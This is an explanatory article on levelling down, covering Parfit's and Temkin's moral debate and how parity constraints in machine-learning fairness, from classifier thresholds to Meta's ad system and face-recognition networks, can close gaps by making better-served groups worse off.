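# Levelling down: when agreement and parity objectives are met by making the better part worse

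## What levelling down means and why agreement can reward it

Levelling down means reducing a difference by making the better-off side worse, with no matching gain to the worse-off side. The term comes from a dispute in moral philosophy over whether equality is good in itself, and researchers now also use it for a fault in machine learning. Many methods for training or supervising AI systems reward two or more things for matching, such as a classifier's error rates on men and on women, a language model's answers to two wordings of one question, or the conclusions of two models in a debate. Improving the worse one brings them closer together, but so does making the better one worse, which is often easier.

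The University of California, Berkeley's withdrawal of its free online lectures is a plain example of levelling down. In August 2016 the US Department of Justice found that the lectures violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly because they lacked captions. To keep the recordings public, Berkeley would have had to make them meet accessibility standards, and it withdrew them instead. Ravipati (2017), in *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures*, reported that the collection held more than 20,000 video and audio files, and that the university would suspend its iTunes U lectures and move those on YouTube behind a campus login. According to Inside Higher Ed, the university had concluded that making the old material accessible would be "extremely expensive". The withdrawal closed the gap between deaf and hearing members of the public by taking thousands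 of lectures away from hearing people, without giving deaf people any.

Besides cost, Berkeley said that much of the material was three to ten years old and little used, and that a login would protect lecturers from people who reused recordings for profit. It also promised new public content with accessible features. Still, Berkeley had other options. Every university that answered Inside Higher Ed's enquiry, including MIT and Stanford, intended to keep its content public. A later settlement, recorded in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Regents of the University of California*, instead requires Berkeley to make all its future online content accessible, along with the vast majority of what it already has online. A court approved the consent decree in December 2022, and the university signed it without accepting the government's findings (US Department of Justice, 2022).

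### The objection in moral philosophy

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, directed it at people who hold that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, then whenever an inequality disappears, that must be an improvement in one respect, whatever the cause. Suppose half the population can see and half are blind. Transplanting one eye from each sighted person to a blind person would close the gap and give the blind sight, and Parfit was inclined to defend a version of that policy. Blinding the sighted would also close the gap, but it would help nobody. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to call even this an improvement in one respect, which Parfit thought many people would find impossible to believe. Egalitarians can answer that they also care about other things, so blinding people is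 worse on balance. Parfit (2012) did not accept this defence, because a moral theory must also be plausible about which facts can make an outcome better or worse.

The American philosopher Larry Temkin accepted the implication but denied that it was absurd. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* traces the objection's force to a broader assumption, which Temkin called the Slogan, that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is so for somebody. He argued against the Slogan with cases unrelated to levelling down, such as a world in which evil people live better than saints. That world seems worse than one in which people fare as they deserve, even if nobody in it is worse off. If justice can matter there without benefiting anyone, fairness between the sighted and the blind can matter too. Temkin still would not blind anybody for the sake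 of equality, because he thought that it "matters some" but "is not all that matters."

In his lecture, Parfit also set out an alternative, the Priority View, which Temkin called prioritarianism. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Parfit compared this with altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. For a prioritarian, blinding the sighted is a loss with no compensating gain. Some critics doubt that the view fully avoids the problem of levelling down. *Prioritarianism* (2014) quotes the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that levelling down removes the benefits with the least moral value and so raises the average value of those that remain. Persson grants that the total still falls, so his argument is a problem only for those who think the average matters.

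### Four ways to close a gap

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the idea of levelling down to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They are concerned with losses to a better-served group that have no causal link to any gain for a worse-served one. Levelling down can also happen when the things compared are not groups of people, so more general terms are useful. A *component* is any of the things that an objective compares, such as a group's error rate, an answer to one wording of a prompt, a debater, or a member of an ensemble (several models whose outputs a system combines). An *agreement objective* is a loss (a number that training tries to make small), reward, constraint or instruction that components satisfy better the more alike they are. A *parity constraint* is an agreement objective that requires some statistic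 to be equal across groups.

Take two components with error rates of 0.10 and 0.30. Each of the outcomes below halves the gap between them.

| Outcome | Better component's error | Worse component's error | Gap | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Levelling up | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Transfer | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Levelling down | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
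| Every component loses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In levelling up, the worse component improves and the better one stays the same. In a transfer, one side loses so that the other can gain, as with the transplanted eyes, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a given transfer is worth making. There is less room for disagreement about levelling down, at least if only errors matter, because it is *Pareto inefficient*, which means that another available outcome is better for some component and worse for none. Here that outcome is the starting point. The last row is worse still, but an objective that measures only the gap ranks it equal to the other three.

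Real cases can mix these outcomes, which makes the figures misleading. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower recall (the share of true cases it finds) for Black patients than for white ones. It therefore misses a larger share of the Black patients who will fall ill. Its designers first change some of its least confident predictions for Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". This raises recall for that group but also produces more false alarms. They stop when any further change would reduce accuracy too much, then close the remaining gap by switching some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk".

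Someone who saw only the final figures would find that one group had gained and the other had lost, and might take this for a transfer. But the whole gain came from the first step and would have survived without the second. The second step leaves white patients' cancers unflagged and finds none in Black patients. (Whether parity could ever justify such a loss is a moral question, which belongs with the use of algorithms in decisions about people.)

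*Collapse* is the extreme case, in which the components agree because the system gives the same uninformative output for every input. If a rule requires every group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate, a system that approves everyone meets it perfectly, and so does one that approves no one. A screening program that gives the result "no cancer" for every patient has zero recall in every group, and therefore perfect parity on recall. If the disease affects fewer than one person in a hundred, the program is also more than 99 per cent accurate, so overall accuracy does not always expose the problem.

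### Why training moves the better component

A small calculation shows how an agreement objective can produce levelling down without anyone intending it. Call the two error rates e₁ and e₂. The first starts at 0.10, which is as low as it can go. The second is stuck at 0.30, perhaps because the data behind it are poor. Training minimises the sum of the errors plus a penalty on the squared gap:

loss = e₁ + e₂ + L(e₂ − e₁)²

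L is the weight on agreement. A small increase in e₁ raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the penalty by about 2L(e₂ − e₁) times that amount. At the starting gap of 0.20, the penalty falls by 0.4L for each unit of extra error. When L is greater than 2.5, this reduction exceeds the one-unit increase in the first term, so training lowers the loss by making the better component worse.

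The deterioration stops when the gap has shrunk to 1/(2L). At L = 5 the gap is 0.10, so e₁ settles at 0.20. The loss falls from 0.60 (0.40 in errors and 0.20 in penalty) to 0.55 (0.50 in errors and 0.05 in penalty). An engineer watching the loss would think the system was improving, but it makes more mistakes than before and the worse component hasn't changed. Increasing L to 10 raises e₁ to 0.25, and requiring strict equality would raise it to 0.30.

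The penalty does no harm below the threshold in this example. The threshold equals 1 divided by twice the starting gap, so components that start 0.40 apart would begin to level down at L = 1.25. A weight that is safe for two nearly equal components may therefore damage the better of two very unequal ones.

The worse component can usually improve to some extent, and whether training levels up or down then depends on which change adds less to the rest of the loss. Suppose that each unit of reduction in e₂ adds c units to some other part of the loss, such as errors on a different task. The reduction also lowers the sum of errors by one unit, so the net increase, leaving aside the gap penalty, is c − 1. Raising e₁ by one unit adds 1 and narrows the gap by the same amount. Training will therefore level up if c is below 2 and level down if c is above 2. (If c is below 1, e₂ would fall even without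 a penalty.) Berkeley faced a similar choice between closing the gap with captions, which were expensive, and closing it with a login page, which was cheap.

One way to prevent levelling down is to stop the penalty from acting on the better component. Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers changed slightly. A *stop-gradient* treats one side of a comparison as fixed in that calculation, so the agreement term can move only the other side. If training holds e₁ fixed inside the penalty, the penalty no longer rewards raising it. The first term of the loss still rises with every extra error, so e₁ stays at 0.10.

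The gap then stays at 0.20 and the loss at 0.60. The protected system therefore has a higher loss than the levelled-down one, whose loss was 0.55, even though it makes fewer mistakes. The device also does nothing for a component that cannot improve. If both components depend on the same network, changes aimed at one can still disturb the other, so experiments, including those on image classifiers, are needed to show how useful the device is in practice.

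Another option is to leave the gap out of the objective. One form, suggested by prioritarianism, counts errors more heavily where they are already high, for instance by minimising the sum of the squares of the two error rates. Levelling down always increases this total, here from 0.10 at the starting point to 0.13 after the better error has risen to 0.20. A *worst-group objective*, which minimises only the largest error of any group, gives 0.30 in both situations, so it neither rewards nor penalises the damage.

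### How to tell who moved

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that research on fair machine learning tends to reduce the performance of two groups to a single number, the difference between them. Readers cannot tell from that number who lost or whether anyone gained. All four outcomes in the table above would look like the same success, a gap cut from 0.20 to 0.10.

The test for levelling down compares each component's performance with its own performance before the objective was applied. For a classifier, the baseline is the same design trained on the same data without the parity constraint. For a debater, it is the answer the model gave before it heard the other side. For a language model given extra training, the original model is a natural baseline, but a copy given the same extra training without the agreement term is better, because further training can change performance for reasons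 unrelated to agreement.

If the better component has fallen and the worse one has not risen, the objective has levelled down. If the better one has fallen and the worse one has risen, the comparison is not enough to tell, because the cancer-screening figures would look the same. A further trial, with the better component held at its old level, is needed to find out whether the worse one keeps its gain.

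## Equal error rates in decisions about people

Banks, hospitals and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a scan or bail. When a classifier serves one group worse than another, its designers often add a parity constraint, and two are especially common. *Demographic parity* requires the classifier to select the same share of every group. *Equal opportunity* requires equal recall, which means selecting the same share of the people in each group who qualify, such as those who have a disease.

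Both constraints fix a relation between the groups' rates but leave the rates themselves open. Designers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint, and Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute levelling down to that choice. Mistakes count equally towards accuracy, whoever suffers them, so the chosen classifier equalises the rates in whichever way adds the fewest mistakes.

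### Why the most accurate equal rule can level down

Suppose a classifier estimates each patient's probability of having a disease and flags anyone at 0.5 or above for a scan. Groups A and B contain 100 patients each.

| Probability of disease | People in A | People in B | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 | No |
| 0.3 | 0 | 20 | No |
| 0.1 | 40 | 20 | No |

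Each group has 52 expected cases. In A the classifier finds 48 of them (36 among the people at 0.9 and 12 among those at 0.6), so its recall is 92 per cent. In B it finds 36, or 69 per cent. A designer who wants equal recall can remove the flags from the 20 people at 0.6 in A or flag more people in B.

| Rule | Recall in A | Recall in B | Expected correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 92% | 69% | 164 |
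| Remove the flags from A's 20 people at 0.6 | 69% | 69% | 160 |
| Flag B's 20 people at 0.4 and about 13 of those at 0.3 | 92% | 92% | 154.7 |

Levelling down loses 4 correct decisions and levelling up loses about 9.3, so the most accurate classifier with equal recall misses 12 more cases in A and finds no more in B. Combining the two would not help. Removing the flag from someone in A with a 0.6 probability of being a case loses 0.2 of a correct decision on average and lowers the expected number of cases found in A by 0.6, so each correct decision lost narrows the gap by three cases. Flagging someone in B with a 0.4 probability also loses 0.2 but raises the number found in B by only 0.4, so each correct decision lost narrows the gap by only two cases.

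Equal opportunity has this asymmetry because it equalises recall. Of two people equally far from the threshold, the one above it is more likely to be a true case, so removing that person's flag changes recall more than flagging the other person. Demographic parity does not have this asymmetry. In the same two groups, the classifier flags 60 people in A and 40 in B, and it can equalise those numbers by removing 20 flags from A, adding 20 to B or doing some of each. Every option reduces the number of correct decisions by exactly 4, so accuracy is not a reason to choose levelling up.

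Group size also matters. If B had 10 people instead of 100, in the same proportions, raising its recall to 92 per cent would reduce the number of correct decisions by less than one, while lowering A's would still reduce it by 4. The most accurate fair classifier would then level up. The risk of levelling down is greatest when the worse-served group is large or the better-served one is small.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the detention of defendants before trial, weighing the violent crimes that detention prevents against a fixed cost for each person detained. They proved that, without a parity constraint, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everybody. Under demographic parity, or a requirement of equal false positive rates (here, the share detained among people who would not have committed a violent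 crime), the best rule still ranks people by risk but uses a different threshold for each group. Only people between the old threshold and the new one get a different decision, and they are the people about whom the classifier was least certain. If the cost of detaining one person is set at half the benefit of preventing one violent crime, the problem becomes one of maximising accuracy.

The proof assumes that risk scores are spread continuously from 0 to 1. Both groups then include people very close to the threshold, and changing the decisions about them barely reduces accuracy. An accuracy-maximising rule will therefore usually drop some people at 0.51 in one group and add some at 0.49 in the other. In the worked example, B had nobody between 0.4 and 0.9, so the whole adjustment fell on A.

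Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effects of parity rules using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. If a court detained the riskiest 30 per cent under a single threshold, it would hold 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Requiring equal detention rates meant that 17 per cent of the people detained were relatively low-risk, and raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9 per cent. Requiring equal false positive rates gave figures of 14 and 7 per cent. This was a transfer rather than levelling down, because the researchers held the number of detainees fixed. Each low-risk defendant detained under a parity rule took the place of a riskier one who was released.

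Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular software toolkits for fair machine learning to see whether they level down. They ran Microsoft's Fairlearn on UCI Adult, US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German Credit, which contains data on loan applicants. (Their text names German Credit for the second test, but the figure caption names Adult.) With both toolkits, enforcing parity lowered the rates of better-off groups. Because these are small benchmark datasets, the tests show that ordinary tools can level down but give little evidence of how often deployed systems do.

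Published results often don't show whether a gap between groups narrowed through levelling up or levelling down. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell helped to write. In one test on criminal-justice data, the toolkit reduced the difference in recall among three racial groups from 0.151 to 0.105, while accuracy fell from 66 to 61 per cent. Those numbers are compatible with levelling up, levelling down or a mixture. The toolkit can also report each group's performance separately, and the paper recommends looking at those results first.

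### When the classifier cannot see the group

A classifier can apply different thresholds to different groups only if each person's group is known or can be guessed. The law may forbid using that information. In US lending, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) analyses the effects of parity both when the classifier can use group membership and when it cannot. It compares the best possible classifiers with and without the parity constraint, assuming unlimited data, so its theorems do not depend on any particular training method. The theorems cover yes-or-no decisions about two groups under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates, and assume continuous scores. The "advantaged" group is the one with the higher rate before the constraint applies.

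If the classifier can use group membership, the advantaged group's rate always falls or stays the same, and the disadvantaged group's rate always rises or stays the same. Allowing a smaller gap can enlarge both changes but never reverses them. Precision, the share of selected people who qualify, rises or stays the same in the advantaged group, because the candidates it loses are its least promising. It falls or stays the same in the disadvantaged group, because the added candidates are less likely to qualify than those already selected.

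That does not rule out levelling down, because "stays the same" covers the worked example, in which B gained nothing. Even when B gains, the gain comes entirely from B's own lower threshold. So A's loss is still levelling down, as in the earlier cancer-screening example, unless the two groups are competing for a limited number of places.

A higher selection rate can also be bad for the people selected. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds 1.5 per cent. Applying that threshold to everyone would screen about 85 per cent of people overall but different shares of each racial group. To screen equal shares of each group without changing the overall rate, doctors would have to lower the threshold for white patients to about 1 per cent, which would include many for whom the expected drawbacks outweigh the benefits,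 and turn away some patients in other groups who should be screened. The groups' screening rates would move in opposite directions, as the theorem requires, and both changes would make patients worse off.

When the classifier cannot use group membership, the two rates can rise or fall together. A parity constraint then penalises people whose features are more typical of the advantaged group and favours people whose features are more typical of the disadvantaged one. Yang and colleagues use the term "masked" for candidates whose features are more typical of the group they don't belong to. A masked member of the disadvantaged group therefore receives the penalty meant for the advantaged group.

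Suppose a lender knows only which of two districts an applicant lives in. District P has 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, each with a 0.6 chance of repaying. District Q has 20 from A and 80 from B, each with a 0.2 chance. The lender approves everyone in P and nobody in Q, so the approval rate is 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. A new rule then limits the gap to 30 percentage points. Approving half of Q would raise the rates to 90 and 60 per cent, with 30 fewer correct decisions on average. Rejecting half of P would lower the rates to 40 and 10 per cent, with only 10 fewer. If the lender therefore rejects half of P, a rule meant to help group B halves the number of loans it receives, and all of those losses fall on its members who live in the mostly group A district.

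Exact parity would make things worse. The lender would have to treat the two districts alike, and the most accurate way to do that is to reject all 200 applicants, which is collapse. If the lender could use group membership, the most accurate way to reach exact parity would be to reject 60 of A's applicants in P, and B would still receive 20 loans.

Yang and colleagues' conditions for these outcomes compare a ratio across people. The ratio is a person's distance from the threshold divided by a measure of how much more typical that person's features are of one group than of the other. A lower ratio means that less is lost for each unit of the gap closed by changing that person's decision. If the highest ratio among removals on the advantaged-looking side is no greater than the lowest among additions on the disadvantaged-looking side, both groups' rates fall or stay the same. If every addition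 has a lower ratio than every removal, both rise or stay the same.

These conditions are demanding. The first has an effect only if the unconstrained classifier selects nobody who looks disadvantaged, as in the lending example, and the second only if it already selects everybody who looks advantaged. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so both groups can lose in less extreme cases. In other cases, the direction of the effect depends on how the groups' features are distributed, and tightening the constraint may reverse it. Yang and colleagues prove that fair classifiers can harm the group they are supposed to help, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

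Leaving group membership out of a model can cause harm even without a parity constraint. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* notes that, in the diabetes example, a risk score that omits race overestimates the risk of white patients and underestimates that of Asian, Hispanic and Black patients, so every group gets poorer treatment. Adding a parity constraint to a deep neural network can also make every group worse off.

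### Parity in Meta's advertising

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice provides a rare test of parity in a large working system. The department had alleged that Meta delivered housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. Meta agreed to bring the race and gender mix of each advertisement's views closer to the mix among everyone eligible to see it, and built a Variance Reduction System to do so. "Variance" means the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two mixes to match. The system lowers the variance by adjusting the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf.

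*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's settlement sets no minimum audience size for an advertisement. Meta could therefore comply by showing it to fewer people in the group that had seen more of it. The settlement also measures parity in views instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has perfect gender parity by this measure.

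To test the system, the researchers ran pairs of identical advertisements for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 each. The advertisements were for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, but labelling one of each pair as a housing advertisement switched the system on for it. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10 per cent without the system and always below 10 per cent with it, so the system worked by the settlement's measure.

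It also reduced the number of people the average advertisement reached by 9.82 per cent across all 36 pairs, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02 per cent. Imana and colleagues examined the effect on each group in six pairs for the hair product, which Meta's usual system showed disproportionately to Black people and women. In four of them, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. In a fifth, one group saw substantially less and the other did not see correspondingly more.

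With only six pairs, and with the two copies in each pair shown to different audiences so that they would not compete, some of the differences could be due to chance. A second experiment suggests that the losses were not an unavoidable result of parity. The researchers split the same $20 into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta's method was therefore Pareto inefficient, at least on this scale. However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of views, and many advertisers do not know the race of the people in their audience.

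Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest why a platform might choose such a method. When competition for users' attention was strong, the most profitable way to meet a parity constraint was to make men worse off without changing outcomes for women. Requiring the platform to show as many of the important advertisements as before prevented this, and the platform bore the cost instead.

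### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

That requirement works because it sets a level, which parity does not. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar requirement for classifiers, called a *minimum rate constraint*. Designers choose the lowest recall they will accept for any group, rather than requiring equal recall, and then look for the most accurate classifier that reaches that minimum for every group. They can also set minimums for precision or selection rates. Lowering the better-served group's recall does not help meet such a constraint.

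In the worked example, a minimum recall of 80 per cent would require the classifier to flag 14 of B's 20 people at 0.4. This would lose 2.8 correct decisions and leave A's recall at 92 per cent. The levelled-down classifier lost 4. Flagging all 20 people would lose the same number and raise B's recall to 85 per cent. Some gap would remain, but the hospital would find 8 more cases in B, and 12 more in A than under parity.

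Delaney and colleagues tested minimum rates on 26 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the two groups. OxonFair chose a separate threshold for each group. For the other methods, the researchers moved a single threshold until the worse group reached the minimum. The table gives average accuracy.

| Minimum recall in both groups | Ordinary training | Adversarial fairness training | OxonFair |
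|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 89.9% |
| 75% | 84.5% | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 75.2% | 81.8% |

Adversarial training, which is meant to stop a network from encoding group membership, did worse than ordinary training at every minimum. OxonFair's advantage grew as the minimum rose, because separate thresholds let it add flags only for groups below the minimum. Its accuracy still fell by about 8 points from the lowest minimum to the highest. Recognising blond hair in a photograph is also a very different task from diagnosing cancer. Delaney and colleagues also show a medical use, setting a minimum recall of 70 per cent for a classifier of skin-disease images.

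A minimum recall for each group doesn't by itself rule out levelling down. If the original classifier has a recall of 92 per cent in one group and the minimum is 60, the search may lower that group's recall whenever doing so improves accuracy. Delaney and colleagues therefore added an option that prevents any group's selection rate from falling. When the classifier selects people by threshold, this also prevents a group's recall from falling, which protects the better-served group.

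Raising recall has drawbacks for the worse-served group too. Of the 14 extra people flagged in B, about 8 would not have the disease. A needless scan may be a small harm, but a loan the borrower cannot repay is a larger one, and Yang and colleagues warn that extra defaults could make the disadvantaged group look riskier to lenders. Somebody has to decide how many such mistakes are acceptable, but under parity constraints that choice is hidden because it follows from maximising accuracy.

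The problem changes if the hospital can scan only 100 people, the number it flagged at the start. To make recall in the worse-served group as high as possible, it would move 12 scans from A's people at 0.6 to B's people at 0.4, which gives both groups a recall of 78 per cent. It then finds about 7 fewer cases in A and 5 more in B. This is a real transfer, because B could not have had those scans if A had kept them. Delaney and colleagues note that whenever there is a hard limit on selections, maximising the lowest group's recall produces equal recall. The objection to levelling down is therefore strongest where the good is not rationed.

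### The moral case for parity

Parfit aimed his objection at people who think that inequality makes an outcome worse, but a defender of parity need not think that. *Deontic* egalitarians object to inequality because of how it came about, for instance because an institution treated one group unfairly. They can agree that blinding the sighted improves nothing. On this view, a hospital or court owes equal error rates to the people it judges, whether or not equality makes the world better.

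This answers Parfit's argument, but it does not show that levelling down gives B's patients what the hospital owes them. In the worked example, they can complain that the hospital misses 31 per cent of their cases, and it still misses 31 per cent after removing the flags from 20 people in A. If the wrong was serving B badly, the hospital is still committing it. The deontic defence succeeds only if the wrong is serving A better than B, so that a hospital that cannot improve its service to B must not give A a better one. That is easier to believe about votes or legal rights, where unequal treatment marks some people as inferior, than about cancer scans.

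People made worse off to equalise error rates may have claims of their own. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unfair Fairness* describes a bail example in which designers close the last of the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants by relabelling some low-risk white defendants as high-risk. Some of those defendants could be jailed before trial just to make the rates match, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

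Another way to compare classifiers is to ask which one a person would choose without knowing their own group. In the example, someone with the disease would have an 81 per cent chance of being found under the original classifier and a 69 per cent chance under the levelled-down one. Members of B have a 69 per cent chance under both, so even someone who knew they belonged to B would have no selfish reason to choose parity. A deontic egalitarian may reply that self-interest is the wrong test of fairness, even behind a veil of ignorance.

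A more practical defence is that levelling down could be a temporary sacrifice that leads to levelling up, because influential people who had to rely on the same poor service as everyone else might press for a better one. Mittelstadt and colleagues take this possibility seriously but find that research on fair machine learning does not do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down on these grounds. This defence needs evidence that the losses will lead to improvement and that the people who bear them know about them. Patients cannot protest about an algorithm removing a flag if they don't know it happened. Parity may even weaken the pressure for change, since a hospital that reports equal recall no longer appears to have a problem.

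The philosopher Sune Holm defends parity on different grounds, using John Broome's principle that fairness requires people's claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, people with equal claims should get equal chances of it. Holm argues that equal error rates apply this principle. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle is about individuals' chances, while parity equalises averages over groups. The example supports their reply. Recall is 69 per cent in both groups, but nobody has a 69 per cent chance of a scan. Every sick person at 0.9 gets one, and no sick person at 0.6 or below does.

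Equalising group averages can also require treating similar people differently. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a court detains white defendants at a risk of 0.1 but black defendants only at 0.2. They point out that a single threshold satisfies another familiar idea of equality, the same standard for everyone. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines group-specific thresholds, and thresholds with a random element, as a moral issue in their own right. Minimum rates share this difficulty with parity, because raising one group's recall without changing the other's usually also means setting separate thresholds.

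A single threshold does not prove fairness either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups 20 per cent of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone he scores above 30 per cent. For black defendants he uses criminal records to separate people with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and detains those at 40. For white defendants he ignores the records and scores everyone at 20 per cent. The scores are correct on average in both groups and the threshold is the same for all, yet he detains only black people. Comparing detention rates would expose the difference, so group rates are useful as a warning even if they make a poor target. An auditor would then have to find the cause, and the remedy here would be to use the white defendants' records.

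## Neural networks trained to be equally accurate for every group

Changing a classifier's thresholds alters its decisions about borderline cases but not the underlying scores. Training a neural network with a parity constraint changes the scores themselves and can make them worse for everyone. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this in networks that recognise features of faces, such as glasses or a smile. Most of the fairness methods they tested narrowed the gap in recall between men and women but lowered accuracy for both.

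### Why the training set hides the gap

Designers train a network on one set of photographs and test it on another. A large network can usually learn the label of every training photograph, even if the labels are shuffled at random. When it does, its training error is close to zero for both men and women, so parity of errors already holds on the training set. The gap appears only on new photographs, because what the network has learned carries over better to one group than to the other.

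Zietlow and colleagues make this precise by splitting a classifier's expected error on an image into three parts:

error = c₁ × noise + bias + c₂ × variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because people disagree about the right label. Bias is the error in the classifier's typical prediction, meaning the one it would give most often if designers retrained it on many different training sets. Variance is the extra error that comes from having trained on one particular set. The multipliers c₁ and c₂ depend on the image and on how errors are counted. Averaging each part over groups A and B, with the multipliers included, gives the gap between them:

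gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

For a simple model on messy data, noise and bias are much larger than variance. Both show up as errors on the training set, so a penalty that balances training errors will roughly balance test errors too. Image datasets usually record only one label per picture, so the formula registers no noise, and a large network has almost no bias. That leaves

gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

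Suppose that a network makes no mistakes on its training set but misclassifies 6 per cent of new photographs of women and 10 per cent of new photographs of men. A penalty that uses only training data compares two error rates that are both zero. In the earlier calculation, the pressure from the penalty was proportional to the gap between the two error rates, so here the penalty exerts no pressure.

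The penalty can still narrow the test gap by making the network worse. Recall is equal across groups when a network collapses or guesses at random, so damage that moves it towards either state also moves it towards parity. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may do this damage by adding noise to the training updates, and that unsuitable synthetic pictures may have the same effect.

Their argument does not prove that the penalty can work only by damaging accuracy. A penalty computed on the training set has no information about which group will do worse on new photographs, but it could improve both groups by luck. The claim that bias vanishes is also only approximately true. If blond men are rare in every training set, a network may fit all its training photographs and still usually misclassify new photographs of blond men, which counts as bias under the formal definition. The penalty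 has no information about this error either, because the error does not appear on the training set.

### Who lost on CelebA

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing methods on CelebA and averaged the results over 13 features that earlier researchers had classed as independent of gender. The methods came from several families:

- Reweighting makes examples from rare groups count for more.
- Domain-discriminative training teaches the network to recognise the group, then removes that information when it makes a prediction.
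- Domain-independent training gives each group its own classifier on top of a shared network.
- Adversarial training tries to stop the network from encoding the group.
- GAN debiasing adds synthetic faces from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator.
- The recall penalty adds to the loss the squared difference between the groups' average scores on true cases.
- FairMixup penalises uneven predictions on blends of images from the two groups.

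The methods used different network designs, so the researchers compared each with an unconstrained network of the same design. The table gives the change in percentage points, with their own method, adaptive g-SMOTE, in the last row.

| Method | Accuracy, worse group | Accuracy, better group | Recall, worse group | Recall, better group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −0.46 | −0.31 | +2.65 | −4.88 |
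| Domain-discriminative | −0.13 | +0.03 | −2.03 | −2.16 |
| Domain-independent | −0.59 | −0.62 | +8.96 | +3.32 |
| Adversarial | −1.44 | −0.51 | −16.37 | −12.70 |
| GAN debiasing | −0.29 | −0.43 | −0.09 | −3.52 |
| Recall penalty | −2.28 | −0.04 | −9.00 | −17.77 |
| FairMixup | −5.08 | −3.43 | −28.65 | −33.04 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | +0.22 | −0.02 | −1.56 | +0.18 |

All seven existing methods lowered the worse group's accuracy, and six lowered the better group's. The recall penalty is the clearest case of both groups doing worse. It cut the recall gap from 12.5 points to 3.8, but recall fell from 61 to 52 per cent in the worse-served group and from 74 to 56 per cent in the better-served group, which left the better-served group with lower recall than the other had at the start.

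Zietlow and colleagues say the better group lost more. That is true of recall under most of the methods, but the worse group lost more accuracy under five of the seven. Domain-independent training is a partial exception to the general pattern of harm, because it raised recall in both groups. It lowered accuracy by producing more false alarms, which some users might accept. Changes of a few tenths of a point could also be chance, especially as the researchers reported each network at its best moment in training.

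Their own method, g-SMOTE, is meant to reduce variance by adding more varied training pictures. An image generator represents each photograph as a point in an abstract space. The method takes a photograph and a few similar ones with the same label, picks a random point between them and generates a new face from it. The adaptive version repeatedly checks which group the network does worst on, using photographs held out of training, and adds pictures from that group.

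This raised the worse group's accuracy while barely lowering the better group's, but it also widened the recall gap from 12.5 to 14.3 points. A designer who looked only at that gap would have chosen the recall penalty.

### When the penalty switches itself off

A fairness penalty sometimes has no effect when there is no gap between groups on the training set. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied MinDiff, a fairness penalty in Google's TensorFlow software. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 6 per cent of blond people are men. MinDiff penalised differences between the networks' scores for blond men and blond women.

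In a small network, the strongest penalty cut the gap in missed cases from 48.8 to 37.1 points and raised overall error from 4.7 to 5.5 per cent. In the largest network, the gap fell only slightly, from 42.5 to 41.6 points, while error rose from 5.0 to 5.4 per cent. One of the large networks fitted its training set perfectly after about 20,000 of 48,000 training steps, so the penalty had nothing left to reduce.

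The penalty had much more effect in the experiments by Zietlow and colleagues, probably because it acted before the network had fitted the data. A strong enough penalty may prevent a perfect fit. Zietlow and colleagues also distorted the training pictures at random, which makes them harder to memorise.

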